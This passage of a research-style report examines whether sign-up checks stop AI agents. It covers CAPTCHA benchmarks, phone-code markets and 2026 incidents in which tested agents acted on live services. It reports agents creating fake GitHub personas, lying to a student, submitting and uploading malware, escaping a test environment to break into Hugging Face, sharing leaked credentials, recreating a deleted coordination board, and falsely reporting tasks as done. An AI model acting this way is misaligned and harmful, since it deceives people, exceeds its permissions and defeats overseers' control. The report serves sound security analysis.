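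Refusals may also have made AISI's scores understate what the models could do. Some models reported finishing tasks when they had done nothing. Others identified the test as a simulation and stopped, or skipped the parts that seemed ethically dubious without saying so. Refusal is a less convincing explanation for the failed identity check, because the crude cards show that models tried to pass it.

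### How well do models solve CAPTCHAs?

Several groups have measured CAPTCHA solving separately from the rest of sign-up. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Open CaptchaWorld*, collected 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as sliding a piece into place or clicking icons in a given order. They left out distorted text and simple image recognition because older software could already solve those. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%, and no other agent got above 25%.

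o3's 40% success rate is a rough estimate. Each agent saw every type of puzzle once, and nearly all the scores are multiples of 5%, so o3 probably solved 8 of 20 puzzles. With so few puzzles, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

*COGNITION* (December 2025) reports an average first-attempt success rate of 42.3% across several models given the same instructions as people. Success rates varied widely by puzzle type, with averages mostly below 20% for counting dice, placing a dot and matching rotated objects. The paper classes puzzle types that models solve more than 40% of the time as broken.

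By June 2026, the best model did much better. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%. Four of the eight agents solved every text puzzle, but Opus 4.6 still averaged 89% on the other nine types.

Song and colleagues then made the test more realistic by surrounding the puzzles with distracting content, making some of them harder, and finally checking how the agent reached its answer. In this last version, a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags fitted the way the puzzle is supposed to be solved.

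| Test | Human score | Best agent | Best agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 20 types | 93.3% | OpenAI o3 | 40% |
| Song and colleagues, ten types on a clean page | Not in the main results | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% |
| Same ten types on a cluttered page | Not in the main results | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% |
| Harder versions of five types | Not in the main results | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% |
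| Eight types with a check on the solving process | Not in the main results | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% |

The 40% and 90% results came from different puzzles, so the rise doesn't measure one year's progress. Still, easier puzzles probably don't explain much of the gap, because most of the weaker agents tested on the 2026 puzzles did badly, with one solving only 9%.

The check on the solving process made the largest difference. On the eight types where Song and colleagues could apply it, Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 66% to 26%. There is no human score for this version, so we don't know how many honest customers would also fail if a service paid less attention to the answer and more to mouse movements. People with disabilities, or with an unusual mouse or screen, seem most at risk. The agents had also not been trained to pass such a check, and a developer could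 presumably work on that.

#### Why second chances favour the agent

Services rarely turn a customer away after one wrong answer, because people make mistakes too. Even in Luo and colleagues' test, they got about one puzzle in 15 wrong. The table applies the formula for repeated attempts to some of these scores, again assuming the attempts are independent.

| Solver | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
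|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2025 puzzles | 93.3% | 99.97% | Almost 100% |
| o3, 2025 puzzles | 40% | 78% | 99% |
| A model that solves 20% of a hard type | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| Opus 4.6 with the check on the solving process | 24% | 56% | 94% |

With one attempt, people beat o3 by 53 percentage points. If attempts are independent, the gap shrinks to 22 points with three attempts and almost disappears with ten. That assumption probably overstates the agent's success, since a model that can't count dice in one puzzle may not be able to count them in the next. But services usually vary the puzzles, and an agent needs to pass only once per account.

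A CAPTCHA that stops three-quarters of attempts can still be useful against someone who needs 837 accounts in two weeks, because they have to make about four times as many attempts, and a service can notice a burst of failures from one address. It is much less effective against an agent that needs only one account and has plenty of time to retry.

These scores could also be too high, because the benchmarks measure only how well agents solve the puzzle. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their pages do not reproduce everything a real service uses to detect bots. A commercial CAPTCHA may check the visitor's browser and the reputation of the network address, then show a harder puzzle or refuse access before the agent has solved anything.

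### What stopped agents on live services

Evidence from real sign-up pages is rarer, because researchers are reluctant to let agents open accounts under false pretences. One case happened by mistake, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to open an account with PyPI, the main public store of Python software, during a test that Anthropic had believed was cut off from the internet. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported that the CAPTCHA on the sign-up page had stumped the model. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* adds that the model eventually passed after failing a series of puzzles.

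Anthropic's timeline shows that the CAPTCHA was only one of the obstacles. The model decided to use PyPI within its first 70 actions but published nothing there until about action 1,395. It spent more than 200 actions trying e-mail providers and about 260 more looking for a phone number, which it never got. AISI had simulated this part in its AWS task. The checks did not keep the model out, but they took up most of a session that lasted at least ten hours, so anyone monitoring it would have had time to intervene.

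Anthropic's researchers later replayed the run up to an early point in the sign-up and asked the model why it was continuing. Part of its reply was that it would abort if it met an identity check that looked genuine. Its answers to such questions were often inconsistent, so this is weak evidence of what it would have done. But if some models do behave this way, identity verification could stop an agent that is able to pass it, because the check makes clear that the next step is fraud.

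### An e-mail from somebody who claims to be an agent

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier published two messages from correspondents that described themselves as autonomous AI agents. Nobody has verified that claim. When a reader suggested that a person might be behind the messages, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both read like AI writing.

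The first correspondent claims to be an instance of Claude with a rented server, $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn it into $10. Its operator had allegedly set three rules. It must not borrow the operator's identity, must not forge documents or defeat identity verification, and must not claim to be human if somebody sincerely asked. It reports that identity verification never stopped it in 20 hours because other obstacles always came first:

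- CAPTCHAs kept it out of four servers of the social network Mastodon, the newsletter service Substack and several other sites.
- GitHub, where programmers share code, refused its network address because it belonged to a data centre. The forum Hacker News let it register but then hid its posts.
- A community on Lemmy, a network similar to Reddit, deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old.
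- PayPal, Stripe and several marketplaces for freelance work would have paid out only after two days, when its time was up.
- Reddit's sign-up page needed more memory than its small server had to spare.

It also found a marketplace for AI agents that required no identification. The only job there that would have paid in time offered a $10.50 prize but required a $13.27 stake, which was more than the agent had.

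Even if the account is true, it doesn't show that identity verification hardly matters or that simpler checks are the main barrier. Identity verification can't stop an agent that has already dropped out at an earlier check, and an agent that got past the CAPTCHAs might have been asked for documents soon afterwards. The correspondent's rules also barred it from getting around such a request, so if one had come up, it should have stopped because of its instructions, whatever its abilities.

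Two of the obstacles, the week's wait for the account to mature and the two-day wait for a payment, depended on the deadline. Anyone planning a serious fraud could probably allow a month, so these delays would restrain a hurried agent much more than a patient one. The CAPTCHAs and the reputation of the network address would still have been obstacles after a month. The shortage of memory was not a check, and a slightly larger server would have fixed it. An agent could also avoid most of these obstacles by using an account that somebody else had already opened.

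The second message describes a check designed for language models. Its author claims to have read the application forms of 257 Lemmy servers that require one and to have found that eight of them, about 3%, contained an instruction meant for software. A person would ignore the instruction, but a language model might follow it and so reveal itself. Unlike a CAPTCHA, which relies on a task that software can't do, this trap relies on how readily language models follow instructions. The server's owner has to add only one sentence to the form, but the author concedes that the trap will catch only naive models.

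## What does it cost to use someone else's account?

An agent doesn't have to pass a sign-up check if it can pay somebody else to do it, so the check stops only those who can't or won't pay. Claude Mythos 5 spent about 260 actions looking for a phone number without getting one, although a large market sells phone verification for pennies. An agent may also pay nothing if it uses an account that somebody has hijacked or that the owner has handed over.

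### The market in phone codes

Sellers with thousands of SIM cards rent out phone numbers to receive a single sign-up code. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks their prices daily for more than 500 services in 197 countries. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in Science, introduced the method.

According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 sellers, shortlisted the ten with the most web traffic, and picked several that publish both prices and stock. A script collects the price and the number of codes on offer for each combination of country and service. The index averages these prices, weighted by stock. If one seller offers 9,000 codes at $0.05 and another offers 1,000 at $0.55, the weighted average is $0.10, while a plain average would be $0.30. The index therefore shows what sellers advertise in bulk, but not how many codes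 they sell or how many work.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country (average over services) | Price per code | Service (average over countries) | Price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
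| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts cost more partly because other users can see an account's number, so someone who wants to pass for a local needs a local number. On Facebook, most readers wouldn't notice that an account posting about an American election was registered with a Russian number.

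Price increases before elections are some evidence for this explanation. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations caused the increases, although they can't identify the buyers from prices alone. The Telegram increase is about 11 cents, which is unlikely to deter anyone trying to influence an election.

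Quality also varies between sellers. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with numbers from one large seller and over 90% with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers, which companies rent to businesses for calls and texts, are cheap, but many services recognise and block them. A number on a physical SIM card looks much more like an ordinary customer's.

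*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a January report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, compares the index's lowest prices for 2025 with those for 2024. The price of a code fell for X and the Russian network VKontakte, rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and stayed the same for TikTok. The researchers also bought finished accounts. Those for X and Instagram cost about one euro cent each, less than the index's average price for a code, so they are probably of low quality.

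### What would 837 accounts cost?

The campaign of 200,000 false posts needed 837 accounts on X if each published 50 posts a day and X suspended a fifth of the accounts daily. At $0.10 a code, 837 codes cost $83.70. If only a share s of the codes work and the buyer also pays for the failures, each working code costs $0.10 ÷ s. The table applies this formula to the two success rates from the Facebook test, and then to some other prices.

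| Assumption | Cost of 837 accounts |
|---|---|
| X's average price, every code works | $84 |
| Same price, 90% of codes work | $93 |
| Same price, 21% of codes work | $399 |
| Average American price, every code works | $218 |
| Average Japanese price, every code works | $4,126 |
| A hired worker for each account, at the $28.64 that GPT-4's test cost | About $24,000 |

Even the $399 is much less than the $3,000 that X would charge to publish the posts through its API. The last row shows that labour could cost far more than the phone number. Each account also needs an e-mail address, a plausible profile and a network address that X doesn't treat as suspicious. Some services ban an address after a failed registration, so a buyer whose code doesn't work can lose the address as well as the money paid for the code.

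Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a program that automatically opened accounts on X, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It had more difficulty on X and Instagram than on TikTok and YouTube. Facebook and Bluesky suspended its accounts immediately, and it couldn't register on VKontakte at all.

The assumed suspension rate may be too high for X. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought likes, comments and other engagement, identified about 30,000 fake accounts that delivered it, and checked them again five weeks later. X had removed 82% of the accounts on its platform, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. If X removed accounts at a constant daily rate d, then (1 − d)³⁵ = 0.18, so d is about 4.8%. At 5% a day, the campaign would need 391 accounts, or $39 worth of codes. But the accounts in the study mostly boosted other people's posts, and X might suspend an account that publishes 50 political posts a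 day much sooner. X might also link the campaign's accounts and close them together, which neither figure allows for.

The buyer also needs a way to pay. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that sellers of fake engagement rely mainly on cryptocurrency, and the models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests could already send it. The correspondent who claimed to be an agent with $4.75 in cryptocurrency could have bought 47 codes for X at the average price. An agent with no money would first have to earn or steal some.

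Payments can still leave a trail. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to follow ten cryptocurrency payments from the NATO experiment to the sellers and reliably traced four. It lost the others where payment companies pooled many customers' money. These results apply only to finding sellers. A buyer who got the cryptocurrency from an exchange that checks identity may be easier to find.

### SIM farms and the police

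On October 10, 2025, police from several countries, working with Europol, the European Union's police agency, raided a SIM farm network in Latvia that rented out phone numbers. A SIM farm is a site with many SIM boxes, which are devices that hold many SIM cards and let software use them. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* reports 26 searches and the seizure of about 1,200 SIM boxes, 40,000 SIM cards and five servers. Police arrested seven people in all, according to CyberScoop. The numbers were registered to people from more than 80 countries, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*.

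Dividing 49 million accounts by 40,000 SIM cards gives 1,225 accounts per card. The true figure is likely lower, because the network had probably used and discarded many other cards. A verification code can be so cheap because one card can serve hundreds of different services, and the seller can recover the card's cost on the popular ones.

Investigators linked the network to more than 1,700 frauds in Austria and 1,500 in Latvia, according to Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*. That is one known fraud for about every 15,000 accounts. Many accounts may have served other purposes, such as inflating follower counts, and many frauds may have gone unreported or happened in other countries.

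The Cambridge averages end in July 2025, so they can't show whether the raid raised prices. Governments can also use laws to raise prices. Britain passed a ban on SIM farms in April 2025, the first in Europe, but the University of Cambridge said in December that it had yet to be implemented. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 the sellers had suspended codes for Russian numbers, though those based in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries.

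A national ban of this kind may therefore have little effect on X or Facebook, where a phone number from almost any country works. It should have more effect on WhatsApp and Telegram, because a scammer who wants to look British there can't switch to a cheaper country's numbers.

### Accounts that need no purchase

A hijacked account saves its new user the price of a verification code, and it also comes with an age, a history and perhaps a verified identity, all of which lead investigators to the victim. Agents give thieves a new place to steal such accounts, because an agent that works for its owner has to store the owner's keys and logins. Krebs on Security reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, did a cursory search and found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. A misconfigured page could reveal every credential the agent used. An outsider with those credentials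 could write to the owner's contacts as the owner, and the messages would look like normal traffic.

Owners also deliberately give agents access to their accounts. OpenClaw is most useful when it can use its owner's e-mail, browser and chat apps. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a personal computer it can by default reach all the files, credentials and services there. If the browser is logged in to a shop that has the owner's card on file, the agent doesn't have to pass a sign-up, CAPTCHA or card check. It can also confirm new accounts that only require a reply to an e-mail.

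An OpenClaw agent was able to delete e-mail belonging to Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab. The commands came from her own computer, so the mail service had no obvious reason to refuse them. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the machine it was on.

### What happened when people misused such agents

For the paper *Agents of Chaos*, 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse six OpenClaw agents. The agents ran on rented virtual machines and had their own e-mail accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Two used Anthropic's Claude Opus and four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

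The sign-up checks caused trouble at the start, and the agents needed substantial human help to open their e-mail accounts. The research archive arXiv also showed a CAPTCHA to an agent that tried to download a paper, apparently because the agent's network address belonged to a data centre, but the agent eventually got the paper. Once the accounts were open, the weakest point was usually the agent's judgement about whom to obey.

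- Agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look plainly harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 e-mails, then the contents of nine.
- One agent refused to reveal a social security number in an e-mail, but disclosed it when asked for the whole message.
- One agent turned away a participant who was posing as its owner. On a later attempt it accepted the pretence, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave the impostor administrative access.
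- After the two weeks, a participant posing as the owner told an agent that a named man was planning violence, and asked it to warn everyone. It e-mailed the accusation to its whole contact list.

The false accusation is the closest of these to the harms that worry Zittrain. The participant didn't need to buy an account or pass the mail service's checks, because the agent already had an account. The agent also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but Moltbook had temporarily suspended its account for an unrelated reason. It was only by luck that an account check prevented the public post.

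Other attempts failed. One agent refused to pass on a message designed to make other agents leak data and spread a false alarm. It refused again when the participant hid the instructions in an image, and it rejected more than 14 versions of a fake administrator's order. Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, not to measure how common they are, and they didn't record every failed attempt, so we can't estimate from their cases how often misuse would succeed. Several participants failed to impersonate the owner before one managed it, but those failures matter less to an attacker who loses nothing by trying again.

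Despite their access, the agents rarely pursued a goal without instructions and usually went back to their owners for guidance, even when told to act alone.

### Which harms does a price deter?

A price deters abuse best when each account earns very little. COTSI cites an earlier NATO study in which €10 bought about 200 fake comments, or five cents each. At that rate, a seller who pays ten cents for a code has to post at least two comments from the account to recover the cost, and about 100 at the Japanese price. Reusing the account gives the service more behaviour to examine, so a higher price and faster suspension reinforce each other.

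Fraud is much harder to deter by making accounts expensive. The Austrian losses came to about $5.3 million, or roughly $3,100 for each known case. That $3,100 would buy 31,000 codes for X, or more than 600 at the average Japanese price. A government that wants 200,000 false posts can also afford these prices, and a person making a bomb threat needs only one account.

The owner of a hijacked or lent account bears most of the consequences of its misuse. They may lose the account, have to pay the bill, or be held responsible for messages sent from it. This gives owners a good reason to limit what their agents can access, but it doesn't deter strangers from giving those agents orders.

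## What happened when AI agents reached live services in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against real people and companies. Testers had given the agents hacking exercises, and the agents looked for solutions on unrelated services. None of them was working for a criminal. Because the testers recorded what the agents did, these incidents provide unusually good evidence of how real checks affect an agent that acts without permission.

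### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had earlier tested models on simulated sign-ups, published the fullest account. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in late July in which seven models tried to break into "cyber ranges", simulated company networks built for testing, and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do.

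In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that Mythos 5 went outside the test in nine of 43 runs (21%). Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI has not shown that it tested both under matching conditions. The runs also influenced each other, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

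In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent failed to get into the simulated network by the permitted routes. It then searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found a real program that it mistook for one a machine in the exercise was downloading. It planned to get malicious code accepted into that program. According to The Hacker News, success would have compromised anyone working on the program's code and anyone who later downloaded its installers, but would not have helped solve the exercise.

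### What GitHub's checks did

The agent first needed a GitHub account. A CAPTCHA stopped one attempt to sign up, but GitHub didn't show one on a later attempt, and the agent got its account. This is little evidence of whether Mythos 5 can solve GitHub's CAPTCHAs, because it didn't have to solve one when it succeeded. CAPTCHA-solving benchmarks can't predict such a result because they present a CAPTCHA every time.

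Someone with a new GitHub account can only propose changes to other people's programs. A person in charge of the program has to accept each proposal, called a pull request. The agent submitted its malicious code as a pull request, so it could succeed only by persuading a human maintainer.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, posted the first public warning about the malware on the project's page, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story. He had no role in the project. More than 20 employers had turned him down for summer internships, and he noticed the malware while looking for GitHub projects to help with to improve his résumé.

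The agent replied that its code was harmless. It also used a second account to pose as an ordinary user of the program and say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Demir did not back down. He told Reuters that he had thought the agent was human because it was "clearly lying" to him. The agent replaced its malicious code with new versions as people objected, but the maintainer closed the request without accepting any of them.

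In its summary, AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code and refusing it. Reuters reports that the maintainer had been warned by Demir. Demir was there by chance, and we don't know whether the maintainer would have caught the malware without the warning.

The agent used the second account to manipulate the review. Maintainers often give weight to other users' comments on a proposed change, which helps only if those users are different people. GitHub's sign-up checks didn't prevent one agent from appearing as two people. The fake reviewer failed because Demir and the maintainer judged the code rather than the number of people vouching for it.

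The agent also tried to reach the maintainers outside GitHub. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows five file transfers and e-mails to both maintainers under invented names. A reader's summary of the report, posted under *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), mentions an e-mail set-up that needed no account. If that is right, no e-mail company had an account to verify or suspend, and the case is an exception to Desai and Riedl's premise that services require accounts.

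AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but the agent came close to causing some. One member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment made for such code, which the agent was briefly able to access. Opening it on an ordinary computer could have exposed the person's files and logins.

### Who noticed, and when

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test machines. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run of the exercise and isolated the machines.

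Demir's warning probably came before this alert. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the worst run lasted 34.5 hours and that the agent was still pressing the maintainer when it used up its allowance of text. The agent therefore had time to answer Demir and revise its code before the run ended. AISI's staff would have stopped the run early if they had discovered the activity much sooner.

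AISI responded quickly once it had an alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had started about three days earlier, on July 25. AISI says its general network monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

Someone reading the agent's reasoning could have recognised its plan much sooner, even though each of its GitHub messages might have passed for a dispute between programmers. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that this model at one point refused to continue, citing plans to manipulate people, take over accounts and get around security controls. The refusal did not stop the agent, and the summaries later resumed.

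GitHub also suspended the accounts, but apparently late. AISI told GitHub about the activity before publishing its report on August 4, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists the suspension among these steps. GitHub told Reuters that it suspended the fake personas under its policies on deception and hacking, but the story gives no date. Public reports of the worst run contain no sign that GitHub's own screening recognised the accounts as fake while the agent was using them.

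GitHub also confirmed that the activity broke its terms of service, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. A service can enforce such terms, like X's rules for automated accounts, only after somebody has found the account.

### One account, several agents

AISI ran its agents separately and did not intend them to communicate. But they all had internet access, and some of them found each other on GitHub. In one run, a Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub account credentials in a public place for other agents to use, and later agents found them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token, a kind of API key, that another developer's agent had left exposed.

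A sign-up check stops very little if a group of agents can share one successful sign-up. The agents that found the credentials never had to solve GitHub's CAPTCHA, and their requests would have looked to GitHub like those of an existing customer. The agents in this case were built on models from more than one company.

Everyone who uses a shared account also shares its rate limit. The Record reports that one agent wrote rules for the others in a shared GitHub repository, including advice on how to avoid using up their joint allowance of API requests. This is one of the few places in the incident where a rate limit visibly affected what agents did. It made them ration their requests but didn't stop them. Suspending the account could also have shut out every agent that depended on it.

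Sol's run provides better evidence on CAPTCHAs than the GitHub sign-up does. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the agent passed four CAPTCHAs while registering with six providers of network services that help users make a machine reachable from the internet. These were commercial puzzles on live websites. The result fits the rapid progress on CAPTCHA benchmarks between 2025 and 2026, but without the number of failed attempts, we can't calculate a success rate.

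Sol then used one such service to make a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. The set-up failed for technical reasons, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server. None of the six providers appears to have stopped the agent, perhaps because ordinary customers also open accounts and connect machines.

### The package on PyPI

On July 30, five days before AISI's report, Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised three real organisations during tests. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, the public repository of Python software. Anthropic believed its test was offline, whereas AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet.

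Judging from the model's long struggle to sign up, PyPI required it to solve a CAPTCHA and, evidently, provide an email address. The model never obtained a phone number, so PyPI must have let it publish without one. PyPI doesn't seem to have asked for an identity document either.

Because of these checks, the model took more than 1,300 actions between choosing PyPI and publishing there. Once it had an account, it didn't need anyone's approval, because PyPI lets programmers publish new packages without review. Other people's computers can install those packages immediately.

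That difference probably explains much of the contrast in results. The GitHub agent infected no users, while the PyPI package stayed up long enough to run on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Somebody outside the test ran the code in each case, but we don't know how many of the 15 systems belonged to ordinary programmers, because security companies also run new packages to inspect them.

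PyPI could reduce this risk by holding packages from new accounts for review, but that would delay honest programmers and require people to do the reviewing. The base-rate problem would also recur, since nearly all new packages are presumably harmless. GitHub largely avoids this burden because the maintainers who review pull requests know the program and have their own reasons to protect it.

The PyPI session and the worst GitHub run both left a supervisor plenty of time to intervene. The sign-up checks at PyPI caused a useful delay, but a delay prevents harm only if someone intervenes during it.

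### The break-in at Hugging Face

After escaping a test environment that was supposed to contain them, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and 13. Stricter sign-up checks would do little against this kind of attack, because the agents didn't get in by signing up for accounts.

Some account checks still mattered. The agents shared credentials, so one agent's access could serve others. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services in an update about the incident. An investigator might trace these accounts, but their owners may have had nothing to do with the attack.

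The agents were harder to control because there were so many of them. OpenAI allowed METR to examine the incident, and METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

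OpenAI later deleted the board, revoked credentials and rebuilt the system that had hosted it. The agents re-created the board by another method and resumed working together, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Revoking a credential is the internal equivalent of suspending an account. It failed here, as suspensions often do on social media, because the users were still active and could find a replacement.

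Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. The outside service noticed first, even though OpenAI had a fuller view of its agents.

The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. According to the security company ThreatDown, Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, which limits the harm to its users.

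In another, smaller intrusion, an OpenAI model attacked a real website during a test run by Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had given a fictional target the real site's name and accidentally left the test connected to the internet. The model got in through a basic security weakness, then found and used credentials to operate the site. The site's login didn't stop the model because the credentials were valid, which was all the login could check. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 and had found no impact beyond the site's own data.

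### The checks compared

The table separates sign-up from later checks because an agent often passed one but not the other. "Who noticed" means whoever first exposed the activity, as far as public accounts show.

| Service | Check the agent met | Did it hold? | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, opening an account | CAPTCHA | It stopped one attempt; a later one met no challenge | AISI's network monitoring | The agent used false accounts to deceive people |
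| GitHub, changing a program | A maintainer's approval | Yes | Demir, a bystander | No infected users; brief access to a tester's isolated environment |
| GitHub, reusing another agent's login | Credentials and a shared rate limit | The credentials worked; the limit made agents ration requests | AISI, in its review of the runs | None found |
| Six network-service providers | Sign-up, including four CAPTCHAs | No | AISI, in its review of the runs | None found |
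| PyPI | CAPTCHA and e-mail address | It delayed the model but did not keep it out | Anthropic disclosed the case | The package ran on 15 systems |
| Hugging Face | Security against intruders | No | Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI identified its agents | A break-in, but no evidence of changes to public models or data |
| Website in Irregular's test | Security against intruders, login | No | Irregular reported it to OpenAI | Affected the site's own data |

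The maintainer's approval is the only check in the table that clearly prevented the harm the agent was trying to cause. It is also the only one that involved examining the harmful code. The CAPTCHAs tested whether the visitor seemed human, and the logins tested whether a credential was valid, so neither could detect malware.

One case in which the maintainer received a public warning doesn't show that human approval works better in general. AISI considers the margin narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance. A bank or telephone company also couldn't ask a knowledgeable volunteer to examine every customer request.

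### How the test conditions limit the lessons

The agents in these exercises were much more likely to attempt something harmful than an agent running errands, because AISI had asked them to break into computers and the filters that might have blocked dangerous steps were off. As Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." So we can't use the ten runs out of 122 to estimate how often agents misbehave for ordinary users.

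The instructions also told the agent not to give up if its first approach failed, according to a line quoted by a reader of the technical report. The prompt named some systems as out of bounds but didn't explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. Schneier, who read the prompt in the report's appendix, thinks the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them.

In some runs, the instructions also wrongly told the agent that the intended route to the solution was forbidden, which made the exercise very hard or perhaps impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks this may have pushed agents towards more extreme methods, but agents also went outside the exercise in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

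It is unclear whether the agent in the worst run knew it was dealing with real people. At one point its reasoning described GitHub as probably "genuinely real", yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI later replayed the session, paused the model just before it submitted the malicious code and warned it of the risks. The model still submitted the code, after apparently convincing itself that the target was simulated.

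This replay weakens the hope from the PyPI case that Mythos 5 would stop at an identity check that looked genuine. If the model can dismiss an explicit warning as part of a simulation, it might dismiss a request for a passport in the same way. Anthropic's researchers suggest that an agent can take its notes and earlier actions as signs that somebody has already approved its course, an effect they call "momentum". If this hypothesis is right, a check would be less effective the later it came in a plan.

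Constantin reports that newer Anthropic models started the same attack far less often in replays. That is encouraging about training, the first barrier in Desai and Riedl's argument, but the replays don't show whether GitHub would stop a newer model that did start the attack.

Some of the test conditions are also closer to real use than they sound. AISI says the models it tested are not commercially available in that configuration. But iTnews notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers for defensive security work without the classifiers built into Fable 5, a related model that is generally available. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also leave out such classifiers.

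The test conditions matter much less for judging the services' checks. AISI set up the agents and the simulated networks, but GitHub, the six network providers and the people who read the pull request were real and did not know about the test. They would probably have responded similarly to an equally skilled and determined agent started by a criminal. A criminal would have chosen a target more sensibly than the Mythos 5 agent did, and might have kept going after the agent's allowance ran out.

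Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes agents that escaped, as OpenAI's did, from agents that testers had connected to the internet by accident or on purpose. He told Scientific American that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of the incidents. AISI is now tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. It has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour it may have missed.

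## Would identifying agents and their owners strengthen the checks?

When Sinan Can Demir warned other GitHub users about malicious code, he thought he was arguing with a person. Nothing on the page showed that the code's author was software, or that it was running on AISI's machines. If GitHub had known both facts, it could have called AISI while the agent was still running. Several companies now want agents to prove who operates them, and some proposals would also link an agent to the person it works for.

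### How an operator signs its agent's requests

Browsers send websites a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the browser and the operating system. Any program can send the same line, so it proves nothing. Web Bot Auth replaces this unsupported claim with a cryptographic signature. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large number of websites, announced it in 2025. It works as follows:

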